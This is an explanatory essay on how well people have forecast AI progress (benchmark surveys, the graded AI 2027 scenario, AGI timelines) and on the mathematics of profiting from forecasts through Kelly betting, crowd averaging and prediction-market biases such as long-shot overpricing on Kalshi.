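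Respondents expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Some had expected the share to rise sharply as people lost their jobs to AI.

Accurate benchmark forecasts also don't show that people can foresee what AI will be useful for. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts. The best AI system scored 1.13, almost exactly as forecast, yet AI had not taken over the work of AI researchers. Epoch AI explains that RE-Bench tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, while real research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once.

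The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has suggested that models become impressive as fast as those who expect rapid progress predict, but useful only as fast as the sceptics predict. The survey partly supports him. But revenue grew faster than either side expected, and customers presumably pay for AI because they find it useful.

### A scenario that ran ahead of events

The clearest overestimate comes from people who expected extremely fast progress. In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI takes over computer programming early in 2027 and becomes far more capable than humans by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

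Each number in the scenario was scored on how fast reality had moved by comparison. A score of 1 means that progress matched the scenario's pace, and 0.5 means that it was half as fast. The average was about 0.65, so changes that took a year in the scenario took about 18 months in reality. If that pace continued, AI would take over programming in late 2027 and become far more capable than humans by mid-2029.

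The answer depends on how we average the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, where events stayed closer to the forecast. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The two authors prefer to average by category, because they are less interested in computing power than in what AI can do with it. This method makes their own forecast look worse, so it is unlikely that they chose it to flatter themselves.

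One of the worst grades was for how much AI speeds up programmers. The AI Futures Project (2026) explained that the scenario started from too high an estimate for early 2025, because METR had not yet published its study in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. By late 2025, AI was speeding up programmers about as much as the group had thought it did at the start of the year, so the low grade partly reflects the mistaken starting estimate rather than slow progress during the year.

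Lifland and Kokotajlo thought most of the story's descriptions had come true. For example, AI agents that could order food or book travel appeared in 2025 but struggled to win many users, as they had predicted. They had also expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the lead was more like zero to two months. These judgments are much less reliable than the numbers, because Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions and some were easy. They admit that one long passage, on how companies train their models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it.

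Progress was 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, but the scenario may still have been at least as accurate as the crowd. Anyone who expected less than about 42% of the scenario's pace would have been proportionally further off, by being too slow. To tell whether the scenario was more accurate, we would need other people's forecasts of the same 15 numbers. We can't check its calibration because it gave no probabilities.

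Other self-graded forecasts have similar problems. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, ends each edition with predictions for the next year. The report's *Predictions* lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%. For the ten predictions made in 2025, it lists two hits, five partial hits and three misses, which is 20%, or 45% if a partial hit counts as half.

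### Whether the same forecasters stayed ahead

If some people understand AI progress better than others, they should do well on many questions. The evidence so far is weak and mixed. Steinhardt judged that in 2023 Hypermind's forecasters did better than Metaculus on MATH, because they gave a narrower range that still contained the outcome. They did far worse than Metaculus on MMLU.

The 2025 survey included people who expected machines to do all human jobs better and more cheaply by 2030 and people who thought it would take longer. Those who expected it by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores, but the two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate. The more cautious group did slightly better on average, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. A year of benchmark scores therefore gave hardly any reason to prefer one group's view of the long term.

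Individual success hasn't been a reliable guide either. Cotra, whose essay on Opus 4.6 was discussed earlier, finished third of the 421. She made new predictions on 14 January 2026, and within weeks she thought the ones about software engineering were much too conservative. This doesn't show that her earlier success was luck, since the people she beat may have been even more conservative. But a forecaster can be among the best in a group and still make the same kind of error as the rest.

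The 2022 tournament also gave little reason to trust accurate short-term forecasters about the distant future. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of various dangers by 2100 were all close to zero.

### How many independent tests there have been

Of the 14 forecasts of what AI systems would score, 12 were too low. Hypermind's forecasters guessed too low on three of four benchmarks in 2022, and the tournament's participants did so on all four AI questions. Respondents to the 2025 survey were too low on four of five benchmarks, though two of those errors were tiny, and LEAP's experts were too low on LiveCodeBench Pro. If the forecasts were independent and each was equally likely to be too high or too low, the chance of at least 12 underestimates would be less than 1%.

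But they are not independent. MATH and MMLU each count twice, and the same improvements in AI tend to raise many scores at once. When o3 appeared, the best score rose from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified and from 2% to about 24% on FrontierMath, so anyone who failed to foresee o3 was wrong about both.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose the errors on n questions have an average correlation of r with one another. For estimating how far forecasts are off on average, they are worth only as much as

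n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent questions. If r is 0.5, then 14 questions are worth about 1.9, and even a thousand would be worth only about two. Nobody knows the real correlation, but it is probably high for benchmarks in mathematics and programming.

If the tournament's four AI questions were independent, a well-calibrated group would have about one chance in a thousand of giving the actual outcomes an average probability as low as the superforecasters' 9.7%, and about one in 25 of going as low as the specialists' 24.6%. If a single cause moved all four outcomes together, those chances would be roughly one in ten and one in four. The superforecasters probably did underestimate AI progress, but the evidence for that is much weaker than four independent failures would provide, and the specialists may just have been unlucky.

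A shared cause can also ruin a carefully built forecast. In 2020 Cotra published an influential model of when companies would be able to afford to train AI that transforms the economy. According to a later assessment by Scott Alexander, quoted by a commenter on Lifland and Kokotajlo's article, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become, but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year. The real figure was about 200%, and that error alone was enough to spoil the forecast. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a 3.7-fold improvement, and 200% to a 243-fold one. Her estimate came mainly from a study of an old image-recognition task on which the easy improvements had already been made.

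We therefore learn more from questions whose outcomes have different causes than from another mathematics benchmark. On the few such questions we have, forecasters overestimated how quickly AI would get better at recognising deliberately altered images and how much public concern would rise, but underestimated revenue growth. This suggests that their underestimates of test scores don't come from a tendency to underestimate everything about AI.

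### Dates for general AI

Nobody can yet score the forecasts that matter most to many people, such as when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. In spring 2026 LEAP asked about AGI, which it defined as AI that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a top-tenth professional on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

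The *AI 2027* team expects it to happen much sooner, but has changed its estimates more than once. During 2025 the estimates moved later. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo then moved his median for AI that can take over programming earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, after several new models appeared. Forecasts at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, followed a similar course. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by one of its researchers, cut the chance that AI could do all AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* later reported that several models of late 2025 and early 2026 were significantly better than expected.

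We should expect people who respond to evidence to move their dates sometimes earlier and sometimes later. Someone who always has to move a date earlier should have noticed the pattern and moved it further the first time. But neither group will know for years whether its revisions brought its estimates closer to the truth.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent tournaments on questions that settle within six to 24 months, and using the results to decide whose long-range forecasts deserve more weight. This can work only if people who forecast the next year well also forecast the next decade well, and the 2022 tournament has not yet provided evidence of that. More of its questions settle in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%.

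## Why being slightly more accurate than others can pay

The record seldom shows who had an edge over the crowd. If a forecaster does have one, its value depends on how wrong the crowd is and how much the forecaster stakes. Both effects are easiest to calculate for bets, where every forecast, stake and gain is a number.

### A bet between two people

Ann thinks an event has a 30% chance of happening and Bob thinks it has a 20% chance. They agree to trade contracts that pay $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, at a price halfway between their opinions, 25 cents. Ann buys, because she thinks each contract is worth 30 cents, and Bob sells. In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, the mathematicians David Aldous and Thomas Bruss work out which of them should expect to gain. They assume that people trade more contracts the better the deal looks.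 Suppose an expected profit of 5 cents per contract persuades Ann to buy 100 contracts and Bob to sell them.

If the true probability is 24%, each contract is worth 24 cents on average. Ann has then overpaid Bob by a cent on each of the 100 contracts, so his expected gain is $1. His estimate was off by 4 percentage points and hers by 6.

To see that this holds generally, write Ann's estimate as p + a and Bob's as p + b, where p is the true probability and a and b are their errors. The price is then p + (a + b)/2. Ann buys κ(a − b)/2 contracts, where κ depends on how much money the two of them have to bet with, and she expects to gain −(a + b)/2 on each. Multiplying these gives

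Ann's expected gain = κ(b² − a²)/4

Whoever has the smaller average squared error gains on average, and neither person needs to know the true probability. The paper assumes that both people's errors are *unbiased*, meaning they average out to zero over many events. The average squared error then equals the variance, so Ann's average gain is proportional to Bob's variance minus her own. This remains true if their errors tend to go in the same direction. The algebra also works for biased forecasters if we use the average squared error instead of the variance.

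A forecaster is unbiased if, for example, his estimates average 30% over all the events whose true probability is 30%. This is slightly different from being calibrated, and he can check only his calibration, since he never sees the true probabilities. When errors are small, the two properties are nearly the same, except for probabilities close to 0 or 1, which Aldous and Bruss leave out.

The same algebra gives Ann's actual winnings if we replace p with the outcome, 1 or 0. Then a² and b² become Ann's and Bob's Brier scores for the event, so Ann's winnings are proportional to Bob's score minus hers. A scoring table for a two-person tournament therefore also shows which forecaster would have won money from the other.

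The formula also shows that a very poor forecaster can do well against a worse one. If the true probability had been 90%, Ann's forecast would have been off by 60 points and Bob's by 70. Her expected gain on the same 100 contracts would have been $65, although her 10-point lead over Bob was only five times his earlier lead over her.

All this assumes that both of them are honest. Someone who knows that the price will be the midpoint can move it by misstating his opinion. If Bob claimed to believe 28%, he could sell at 29 cents.

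Aldous and Bruss find a similar advantage in games of skill. Two players will bet on a game at even odds only if each thinks he is the better player. A player who judges skill more accurately than his opponents wins money on average across opponents of all levels, because they accept games against him that they should refuse. This is true of weak players too, because the money comes from judging which games to accept.

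### Growth from repeated bets

Ann and Bob could afford to lose their bet. Someone who bets repeatedly with the same money also has to decide how much to risk each time. *The Kelly Criterion*, a set of notes hosted by Stanford University, gives the example of a gambler with $100 who can bet 300 times, at even odds, on a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. If he stakes $1 each time, he can expect to make $60. Staking everything on every toss would maximise his average wealth, but the first tail would leave him with nothing. If he instead stakes 20% of whatever he has, he will typically end with about $42,000.

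"Typically" matters here because averages are misleading when gains and losses multiply. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny, 2023) describes a population of cells that either doubles or shrinks to a third of its size in each period, with equal probability. A typical pair of periods contains one doubling and one collapse, which leaves 2 × 1/3, or two-thirds, of the cells. The population therefore tends to shrink over time, even though it is multiplied by 7/6 per period on average. After 20 periods, the typical population is below 2% of its original size, while the average over all possible histories is about 22 times the original because a few extremely lucky histories raise it.

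Taking logarithms solves this problem because it turns multiplication into addition, and the average of the logarithms settles down over many bets. The long-run growth rate is therefore the average logarithm of the factor by which each bet multiplies the gambler's wealth. Staking the share of wealth that maximises this rate is called *Kelly betting*, after John Kelly of Bell Labs, although the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli had proposed maximising the logarithm of wealth two centuries earlier.

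Suppose a market prices a $1 contract at c, and charges no fees. This price is now the crowd's forecast. A forecaster who believes that the probability is q, and that q is higher than c, stakes the following share of her wealth under Kelly's rule:

(q − c)/(1 − c)

*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that her wealth is then multiplied by q/c if the event happens and by (1 − q)/(1 − c) if it does not. If q is lower than c, she bets against the event, and the same two multipliers apply.

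In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AI winning a Mathematical Olympiad gold medal at 2.3%, while AI specialists put it at 8.6%. If a market had used 2.3% as its price, a specialist who believed her group's forecast and bet by Kelly's rule would have staked about 6% of her wealth. When AI succeeded, she would have had 3.7 times her starting wealth. If it had failed, she would have lost the 6%.

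### What the growth rate measures

To find the growth rate we need to measure how far a forecast is from the truth. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* does this by asking how much worse a forecaster's log score will be, on average, than that of someone who knows the true probability. It is zero if the forecaster is exactly right and grows faster the further the forecast moves away. For a true probability p and a forecast q,

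D(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The bettor's wealth is multiplied by q/c with probability p, and by (1 − q)/(1 − c) otherwise, so her average growth per bet is

p ln(q/c) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − c)) = D(p, c) − D(p, q)

This is the crowd's distance from the truth minus her own. Each distance measures how far a log score falls short, on average, of the same perfectly informed person's, so the difference between them is her expected lead over the crowd. The link also holds for each single bet, because when the event happens, the logarithm of q/c is her log score minus the crowd's. After any number of bets, her wealth is her starting wealth multiplied by e raised to her total lead.

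Kelly (1956) derived this result from communication theory in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. He imagined a gambler who receives messages about the outcome over an unreliable line while there is still time to bet at fair odds. Kelly found that the fastest rate at which the gambler's capital can grow equals the rate at which the line transmits information.

The identity supports the claim that being more accurate than others is enough, because only the difference between the two distances matters. It also gives the value of a small advantage, which varies enormously.

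| | Large crowd error | Small crowd error |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 90% | 90% |
| Crowd (market price) | 50% | 88% |
| Forecaster | 60% | 89% |
| Crowd's divergence from the truth | 0.368 | 0.0020 |
| Forecaster's divergence from the truth | 0.226 | 0.0005 |
| Growth per bet | 0.142 | 0.0015 |

The forecaster who is 30 points from the truth gains almost a hundred times as much per bet as the one who is one point away. She would typically double her money in five bets, while the other would need about 470. She earns only about two-fifths of what she could with perfect knowledge, compared with about three-quarters for the more accurate forecaster, but there is far more to win when the crowd is badly wrong.

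Such growth couldn't continue for long. Nobody can win more money than the market contains, a fact Beygelzimer and colleagues use in one of their proofs. A trader who starts with 1% of the money can multiply it at most a hundredfold, and at a growth rate of 0.142 per bet she would reach that limit in 33 bets. Long before that, her own bets would have moved the price towards her forecast. In a market where everyone is a Kelly bettor, the price is the average of their beliefs weighted by their wealth, so a forecaster's beliefs affect it more as she gets richer.

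A crowd that is 40 points from the truth may not be offering any bets. Crawford's neighbours were probably very wrong about covid in February 2020, but they weren't offering odds on it.

Closeness to the truth also has to be measured by divergence, not percentage points. Suppose the true probability is 98%, the market says 90% and a forecaster says 99.99%. She is about 2 points from the truth, while the market is 8 points away. Her expected Brier score is clearly better than the market's, and she would expect to win a midpoint bet like Ann and Bob's. But under Kelly's rule she would stake 99.9% of her wealth, and her wealth would shrink by about 3.5% per bet on average, because she would lose nearly everything in the 2% of cases where the event doesn't happen. This is also why people who give probabilities near 0% or 100% need to be much more careful than those who give 60%.

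### Right about the direction and still losing

Overconfidence can be just as costly near the middle of the scale. Suppose an event has a 55% chance, the market says 50% and a forecaster says 65%. She is right that the market is too low, and every dollar she bets has an expected profit of 10 cents. But she is 10 points from the truth and the market only 5. Kelly's rule tells her to stake 30% of her wealth on each bet, and her growth rate is

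0.55 ln(1.3) + 0.45 ln(0.7) = −0.016

Her wealth typically shrinks by about 1.6% per bet, or about 80% over a hundred bets. Her average wealth still rises by 3% per bet because, as with the cells, a few improbable runs of wins would make her extremely rich.

Her forecasts would make money if she staked less. The table shows the growth for different stakes when the true chance is 55% and the market price implies 50%.

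| Share of wealth staked | Belief that would justify the stake | Growth per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.5% | +0.38% |
| 10% | 55% | +0.50% |
| 15% | 57.5% | +0.37% |
| 20% | 60% | −0.01% |
| 30% | 65% | −1.6% |

The best stake is 10%. Staking 5% gives up only a quarter of the growth, while staking 20% gives up all of it. Since the forecaster doesn't know the true probability, she has good reason to err on the low side.

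For bets near even odds, Aldous and Bruss approximate the growth rate as 2(δ² − ξ²), where δ is the distance between the true probability and one half, and ξ is the forecaster's error. At even odds δ is also the crowd's error, so under full Kelly staking she gains only if her error is smaller than the crowd's. Here the formula gives 2(0.05² − 0.10²), or −1.5%, which is close to the exact figure.

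Gamblers who know this often use *fractional Kelly*, which means staking a fixed fraction, such as a half, of what Kelly's rule recommends. Half Kelly would have our forecaster stake 15% and grow by 0.37% per bet. People usually justify this as a rough precaution, but Beygelzimer and colleagues found a more exact meaning for it. Staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full amount on a revised belief:

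λq + (1 − λ)c

This is an average of the forecaster's estimate and the crowd's. With λ at one half, the forecaster's 65% and the crowd's 50% average to 57.5%, for which the full Kelly stake is 15%. So betting less than Kelly's rule recommends is equivalent to giving the market's estimate more weight.

The best weight depends on how much the forecaster knows compared with the market. If her estimate rests on 20 independent observations and the market's on 80 others, her estimate should get a weight of 20%. Real forecasters can seldom count their observations, so the paper also suggests letting results set the weight. In effect, a forecaster can set aside half her money and use the other half for full Kelly bets, never moving money between the two. She can't lose more than half of what she started with. If her forecasts are good, the betting half will eventually hold most of her money, and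 her overall stakes will approach full Kelly.

### Benter's horses

William Benter, the best-known user of these ideas, ran a computerised betting operation on horse races in Hong Kong. *Computer Based Horse Race Handicapping and Wagering Systems* (Benter, 1994) describes a statistical model that estimated each horse's chance of winning, and a method for combining its estimates with the probabilities implied by the public's bets.

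One way to combine the model's and the public's probabilities for each horse is to raise them to different powers, multiply them and rescale the results so that they add up to 100% for the race. Forecasters can choose the powers that would have given the best forecasts in past races. If the public's odds deserve most of the weight, a horse that the model gives 30% and the public gives 20% may end up at 22% or 23%. Much of the apparent bargain disappears because the public's bets reflect information that the model doesn't have. The remaining gap is a better estimate of how far the public has mispriced the horse.

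Benter reported significant profits over five years of actual betting. This evidence is unusually direct because he bet money on his forecasts. But it is his own account, and people whose systems lose money have less reason to write one. According to *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), he used fractional Kelly staking to limit the damage from errors in his estimates, and he kept his bets small enough to allow for their effect on the odds.

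Grady and colleagues tested whether AI models could do something similar. Each model placed bets throughout a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, using past results, player statistics and bookmakers' odds to build its own forecasting system. Every model lost money on average over its five attempts. The best, GPT-5.4, lost 8%, and several models went bankrupt in some attempts. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, so even a bettor whose forecasts were as good as the odds would have lost about 5% of everything staked. But the researchers also found that the models allowed poorly for errors in their own estimates, and heavy stakes would have magnified the effect of those errors. The test covers a single season and models available by early 2026, so it doesn't show what AI can do in general.

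### Less accurate than the market and still profitable

Hubáček and Šír (2020) argue in *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* that a forecaster can make money from a market without being more accurate than it. In one of their examples, a team has a 60% chance of winning, the bookmaker says 50% and the bettor says 90%. Her error is three times as large as his, but she is right that his estimate is too low, which is all she needs to know to choose a side. If she bets a fixed small amount each time, she can expect a 20% return, though she thinks it will be 80%. Under full Kelly staking, she would bet 80% of her wealth each time, and her wealth would typically shrink by a quarter with each bet.

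The bettor has an advantage because the bookmaker has to name a price first. She picks the wrong side only if his price falls between her estimate and the truth. If all three were unrelated random numbers, his price would be the middle one a third of the time, so she would pick the right side in two bets out of three, even though her estimates were no better than his.

Real prices are far better than random numbers, so whether she profits depends on how her errors relate to the market's. A forecaster who makes exactly the same errors as the market always agrees with its price, so she never finds a bet. Hubáček and Šír also give an example at the opposite extreme, a match in which each team has a 50% chance of winning. The bookmaker gives the home team 30% and the bettor gives it 70%. They are equally far from the truth, so her growth under full Kelly is zero, as the identity implies. Under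 half Kelly it is 0.087 per bet, which would double her money in eight bets.

This is consistent with the identity. Betting half Kelly means acting on the average of her estimate and the bookmaker's, and the average of 30% and 70% is 50%, the true probability. She therefore acts on a more accurate forecast than the bookmaker's, even though her own is no better. The identity doesn't cover fixed stakes, because it applies only to people who stake the full Kelly amount on what they believe.

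For a more realistic case, suppose a market's prices are typically 5 percentage points from the true probability and a forecaster's estimates are typically 10 points from it. Assume also that probabilities are near 50%, there are no fees, and both sets of errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. The table shows how she would do with full Kelly stakes, how much she would make if she always traded one $1 contract on the side she favours, and how much weight her estimate should get when averaged with the price.

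| Correlation between her errors and the market's | Growth per bet, full Kelly | Profit per contract, fixed stakes | Best weight for her opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.5% | +1.8 cents | 20% |
| 0.25 | −1.5% | +1.0 cent | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | −1.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −1.5% | −1.4 cents | −25% |

Under full Kelly she loses at the same rate in every row, because the rate depends only on how far her opinion and the price each are from the truth. With fixed stakes she makes money whenever the correlation is below 0.5, which is also when giving her opinion some weight can improve on the price alone. With no correlation, a blend that gives her opinion 20% of the weight is typically 4.5 points from the truth, compared with 5 for the price, and staking the full Kelly amount on that blend gives growth of about 0.1% per bet. When the correlation is above 0.5, she would do better to adjust the price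 slightly away from her own opinion.

The limit of 0.5 is the market's typical error, 5 points, divided by hers, 10 points. A forecaster whose errors were typically 20 points would need a correlation below 0.25. Both limits reflect the same requirement that when a forecaster disagrees with the price, the truth should tend to lie on her side of it.

Being slightly more accurate than the crowd is therefore neither necessary for making a profit nor enough to guarantee one. A less accurate forecaster can still profit if she knows something that corrects some of the crowd's errors and gives her own opinion no more weight than it deserves. But even if she is right about where the crowd is wrong, she can lose money by overestimating how wrong it is and betting too much. Someone who reads what everyone else reads may forecast very well and still know little that the price doesn't already reflect.

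Hubáček and Šír tested their idea on 9,093 NBA basketball games played between 2006 and 2014. They trained a model to predict the winner from player statistics while penalising it for staying close to the bookmakers' probabilities. The bookmakers' favourites won about 69% of the time. A moderate penalty reduced the share of games in which the model picked the winner from 67.6% to 67.2%, but raised its profit from 0.4% to 1.7% when it spread its stakes to get the most expected profit for a given amount of risk. With equal stakes on every bet, the model lost money at every level of penalty, though the penalty cut the loss from 5.1% to as little as 0.4%, which is less than the bookmakers' margins of roughly 2.5% to 4.5%.

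The direction of the effect supports the theory, but the profit is less certain. The researchers tried several levels of penalty, and 1.7% was the best result. They calculated their margins of error by training the model ten times and betting on the same games each time, so the margins don't include luck in the games. Over 9,093 equal bets at even odds, that luck alone would typically move the average return by about one percentage point.

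## How hard the crowd is to beat, and what consumes an edge

A forecaster can profit only from the crowd's mistakes, which tend to be smaller than those of its individual members. Even when a forecaster knows better, fees, competitors and the limited money on the other side of the bet can use up the advantage.

### Why averages beat most of their members

Suppose three people estimate a quantity whose true value is 100, and they say 80, 110 and 140. Their errors are 20, 10 and 40, so their squared errors are 400, 100 and 1,600, which average 700. The average of their estimates is 110, and its squared error is only 100. The difference of 600 is exactly the spread of their opinions, meaning the average squared distance between each estimate and 110. This works for any set of numbers:

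crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of opinions

Since the spread can't be negative, the average forecast's squared error is never larger than the average squared error of its members, and it is smaller whenever they disagree. The same holds for Brier scores, which are also squared errors. The average can still be less accurate than most of its members if one of them is far off. If the true value is 100, for example, estimates of 100, 100 and 160 average 120, which is worse than two of the three.

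Averaging doesn't remove errors that people share. If all three people had relied on the same faulty source and guessed 30 higher, they would have said 110, 140 and 170. Their spread would still be 600, but their average squared error would be 2,200, so the crowd's squared error would be 1,600. The crowd would be off by 40, and the person who said 110 would easily beat it. Something like this happened in the AI Digest survey, where all the respondents received the same outdated revenue figure, an error that averaging couldn't correct.

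Making a crowd bigger doesn't help much when its members make similar mistakes. If each person is typically off by 10 points, and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten people is typically off by 7.4 points and the average of a thousand by 7.1. To beat a large crowd, a forecaster therefore has to find a mistake that most of its members are making. Avoiding the random mistakes that individuals make gains him little, because these mostly cancel out in the average.

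### How much room there is above the crowd

The crowd's forecasts may also be close to the best anyone can make. *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010) compared betting markets with simple models on more than 7,000 American football games, nearly 20,000 baseball games and 97 films. The football model can be worked out by hand. Home teams win 58% of games, so the model starts at 58% and adds half the difference between the two teams' win rates over their last 16 games. If the home team won 75% of its last 16 games and the visitors won 50% of theirs, the model gives the home team a 70.5% chance of winning.

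The Las Vegas market's predictions of the final point difference were typically off by 13.3 points, and the model's by about 13.7, or 3% more. A rule that considered only home advantage was off by 14.5. For films, a play-money market predicted opening-weekend revenue, and the competing model used the number of screens and web searches. The model's error was 6% larger on a logarithmic scale. In dollars, the market was typically off by a factor of about 1.9 and the model by 2.0.

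Each week, the researchers also asked 100 internet workers to estimate teams' chances in upcoming football games, and paid them 3 cents per forecast regardless of accuracy. The average answer of those who called themselves confident was almost as accurate as the Las Vegas market, though much worse calibrated. Goel and colleagues concluded that the first two or three pieces of information provide nearly all the predictive power, and that there may be severe limits to prediction in general. They acknowledged that differences of a few per cent could still add up to large gains for someone who bets often.

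Reeves has since cited the study to argue that AI forecasters may soon reach such a limit. Scott Alexander replied in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that 3% sounds small only because football is so hard to predict. Learning how good the two teams are reduces the typical error by 0.8 points, and switching from the model to the market price reduces it by another 0.4, half as much. Leagues also use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched, so nobody could improve much on the football market, while world politics may be more predictable.

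Alexander's evidence is that professional forecasters on Metaculus, answering mostly geopolitical questions, beat a constant answer of 50% by 0.13 in Brier score, while the football markets beat it by only 0.04. This evidence is weaker than it looks, and a comparison with the base rate would be fairer. If one geopolitical question in ten resolves yes, someone who knows only that frequency and always answers 10% will score 0.09, beating the constant 50% by 0.16 with no skill in telling the questions apart.

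Alexander then guesses how good a forecaster could possibly be. He imagines a market that skilled forecasters have priced at 50%, on an event that will happen, and asks what probability the best possible AI would give it on average. If AI beats the best human forecasters by as much as markets beat simple models, he gets 54%. If it beats them by as much as Samotsvety, the group Steinhardt hired, beats ordinary superforecasters, he gets 56%. If top forecasters are as far from perfection as top chess players seem to be, he gets 62%. He calls this napkin maths, admits that he relied increasingly on AI for the calculations, and says the true figure could be completely different.

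Even 4 points would be worth more than it sounds. A calibrated forecaster will sometimes move the price the wrong way, because she doesn't know which events will happen. To average 54% on events that happen, she would have to move a 50% price by about 14 points each time, to 64% or 36%, and be right about the direction 64% of the time. With Kelly stakes at fair odds, she would double her money in about 17 bets. To average 62%, she would have to move the price by about 24 points and be right about three times in four. If Alexander's guesses are roughly right, a sufficiently good forecaster could make a lot of money in today's markets, at least before costs.

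### Where prediction markets err

The best evidence of errors in market prices comes from Kalshi, an American exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) analysed more than 300,000 prices from the exchange's opening in 2021 to April 2025. Events with higher prices were generally more likely to happen, and prices became more accurate as the closing date approached. But people overpaid for long shots. Buyers of contracts under 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average.

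The errors are small in percentage points. If events priced at 5 cents happen 3% of the time, the price is only 2 points too high, yet buyers lose 40% of what they pay on average. Someone who takes the other side pays 95 cents for a contract worth 97 on average, a gain of about 2%. Each win earns only 5 cents, so one loss wipes out the profits of 19 wins. An error that loses buyers a large share of their money can therefore offer only a small profit to those who bet against it, which may help explain why it persists.

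Bürgi and colleagues found the bias at every point from ten days before closing to the last trade. It was strongest in the least-traded fifth of contracts, but among the rest, more trading did not clearly reduce it. It was less than half as strong in early 2025 as in 2024, so competitors may be removing it.

Market prices are also less reliable for distant events. Bürgi and colleagues describe a 2013 study by Lionel Page and Robert Clemen of InTrade, an earlier prediction market, which found that long shots were too expensive and favourites too cheap when the closing date was far off, but not when it was close. Page and Clemen explained this by the interest traders give up while they wait. If money can earn 5% a year elsewhere, a dollar paid in two years is worth about 91 cents today, so traders won't pay more than that even for a certainty. And if an event two years away has a 2% chance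 but trades at 6 cents, betting against it costs 94 cents for an expected gain of 4 cents, which is less than the interest. A forecaster can be clearly more accurate than such a price and still have no reason to trade. Many of the biggest questions about new technology have distant dates, so their prices are poor evidence of what the crowd believes.

Thin trading also leaves errors uncorrected. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) tests election forecasts by calculating what a trader would have earned by betting on them. In the 2024 House of Representatives races, a trader following the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight would have earned 58 cents for every dollar bet against Kalshi's prices in individual districts. Those contracts were six days old and attracted less than a thousandth of the money traded on Kalshi's election contracts. In the presidential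 contests, which drew more than $200 million, no statistical model made money against Kalshi. Returns on the Senate races were close to zero.

A trader who bet on the presidential winner on Kalshi using prices from Polymarket, a rival exchange that uses cryptocurrency, would have earned 73 cents per dollar. So even heavily traded prices can differ enough between exchanges to matter. But this was a single event, and the trader may only have been lucky. House districts are only somewhat better evidence, because a national swing affects many of them at once.

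Most markets are closer in size to those on House districts than to those on the presidency. The median contract in Bürgi and colleagues' data attracted about $9,000 in total trading, while the busiest tenth averaged more than $500,000. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) counts 6,609 political markets on Kalshi, which make up 3.1% of its markets but 13.3% of its trading. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* found 2,821 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket about risks such as wars and bank failures. These markets averaged about $1.3 million in trading, but the median was only $82,000. Forecasters are therefore most likely to find an edge in small markets, where they can bet the least.

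### Who wins and who loses

On Kalshi, a trader who posts an offer and waits is a *maker*, and one who accepts somebody else's offer is a *taker*. Bürgi and colleagues found that takers lost 31% on the average contract and makers lost 10%. Takers bought most of the cheapest contracts and paid the fees.

Makers seem to do better in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026), a later study of 41.6 million trades. On questions about a particular person or company, makers won 63.4% of the time. They gained 16 cents a contract when they won and lost 23 cents when they lost, for an average profit of 1.9 cents. On broad questions, such as the rate of inflation, they averaged 0.8 cents a contract.

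The two results are compatible because one averages percentages and the other averages cents. A maker who loses everything on a 5-cent contract and gains 10 cents on an 80-cent one has an average return of −44%, but makes 5 cents overall. The studies also cover different periods and kinds of question.

Makers profited even though some of the people they traded with knew the answer. In February 2026, traders exchanged 888,006 contracts on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl. His stepson had mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and members of the fraternity bet on what they had heard. The price of Yes fell from about 70 cents to 30, and Bezos did not attend. Bartlett and O'Hara found that makers could afford to lose money to informed traders because other traders habitually pay too much for Yes. On questions about single people and companies, traders overpaid at all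 prices, not only for long shots. A maker can profit from this habit without forecasting any particular event better than the market.

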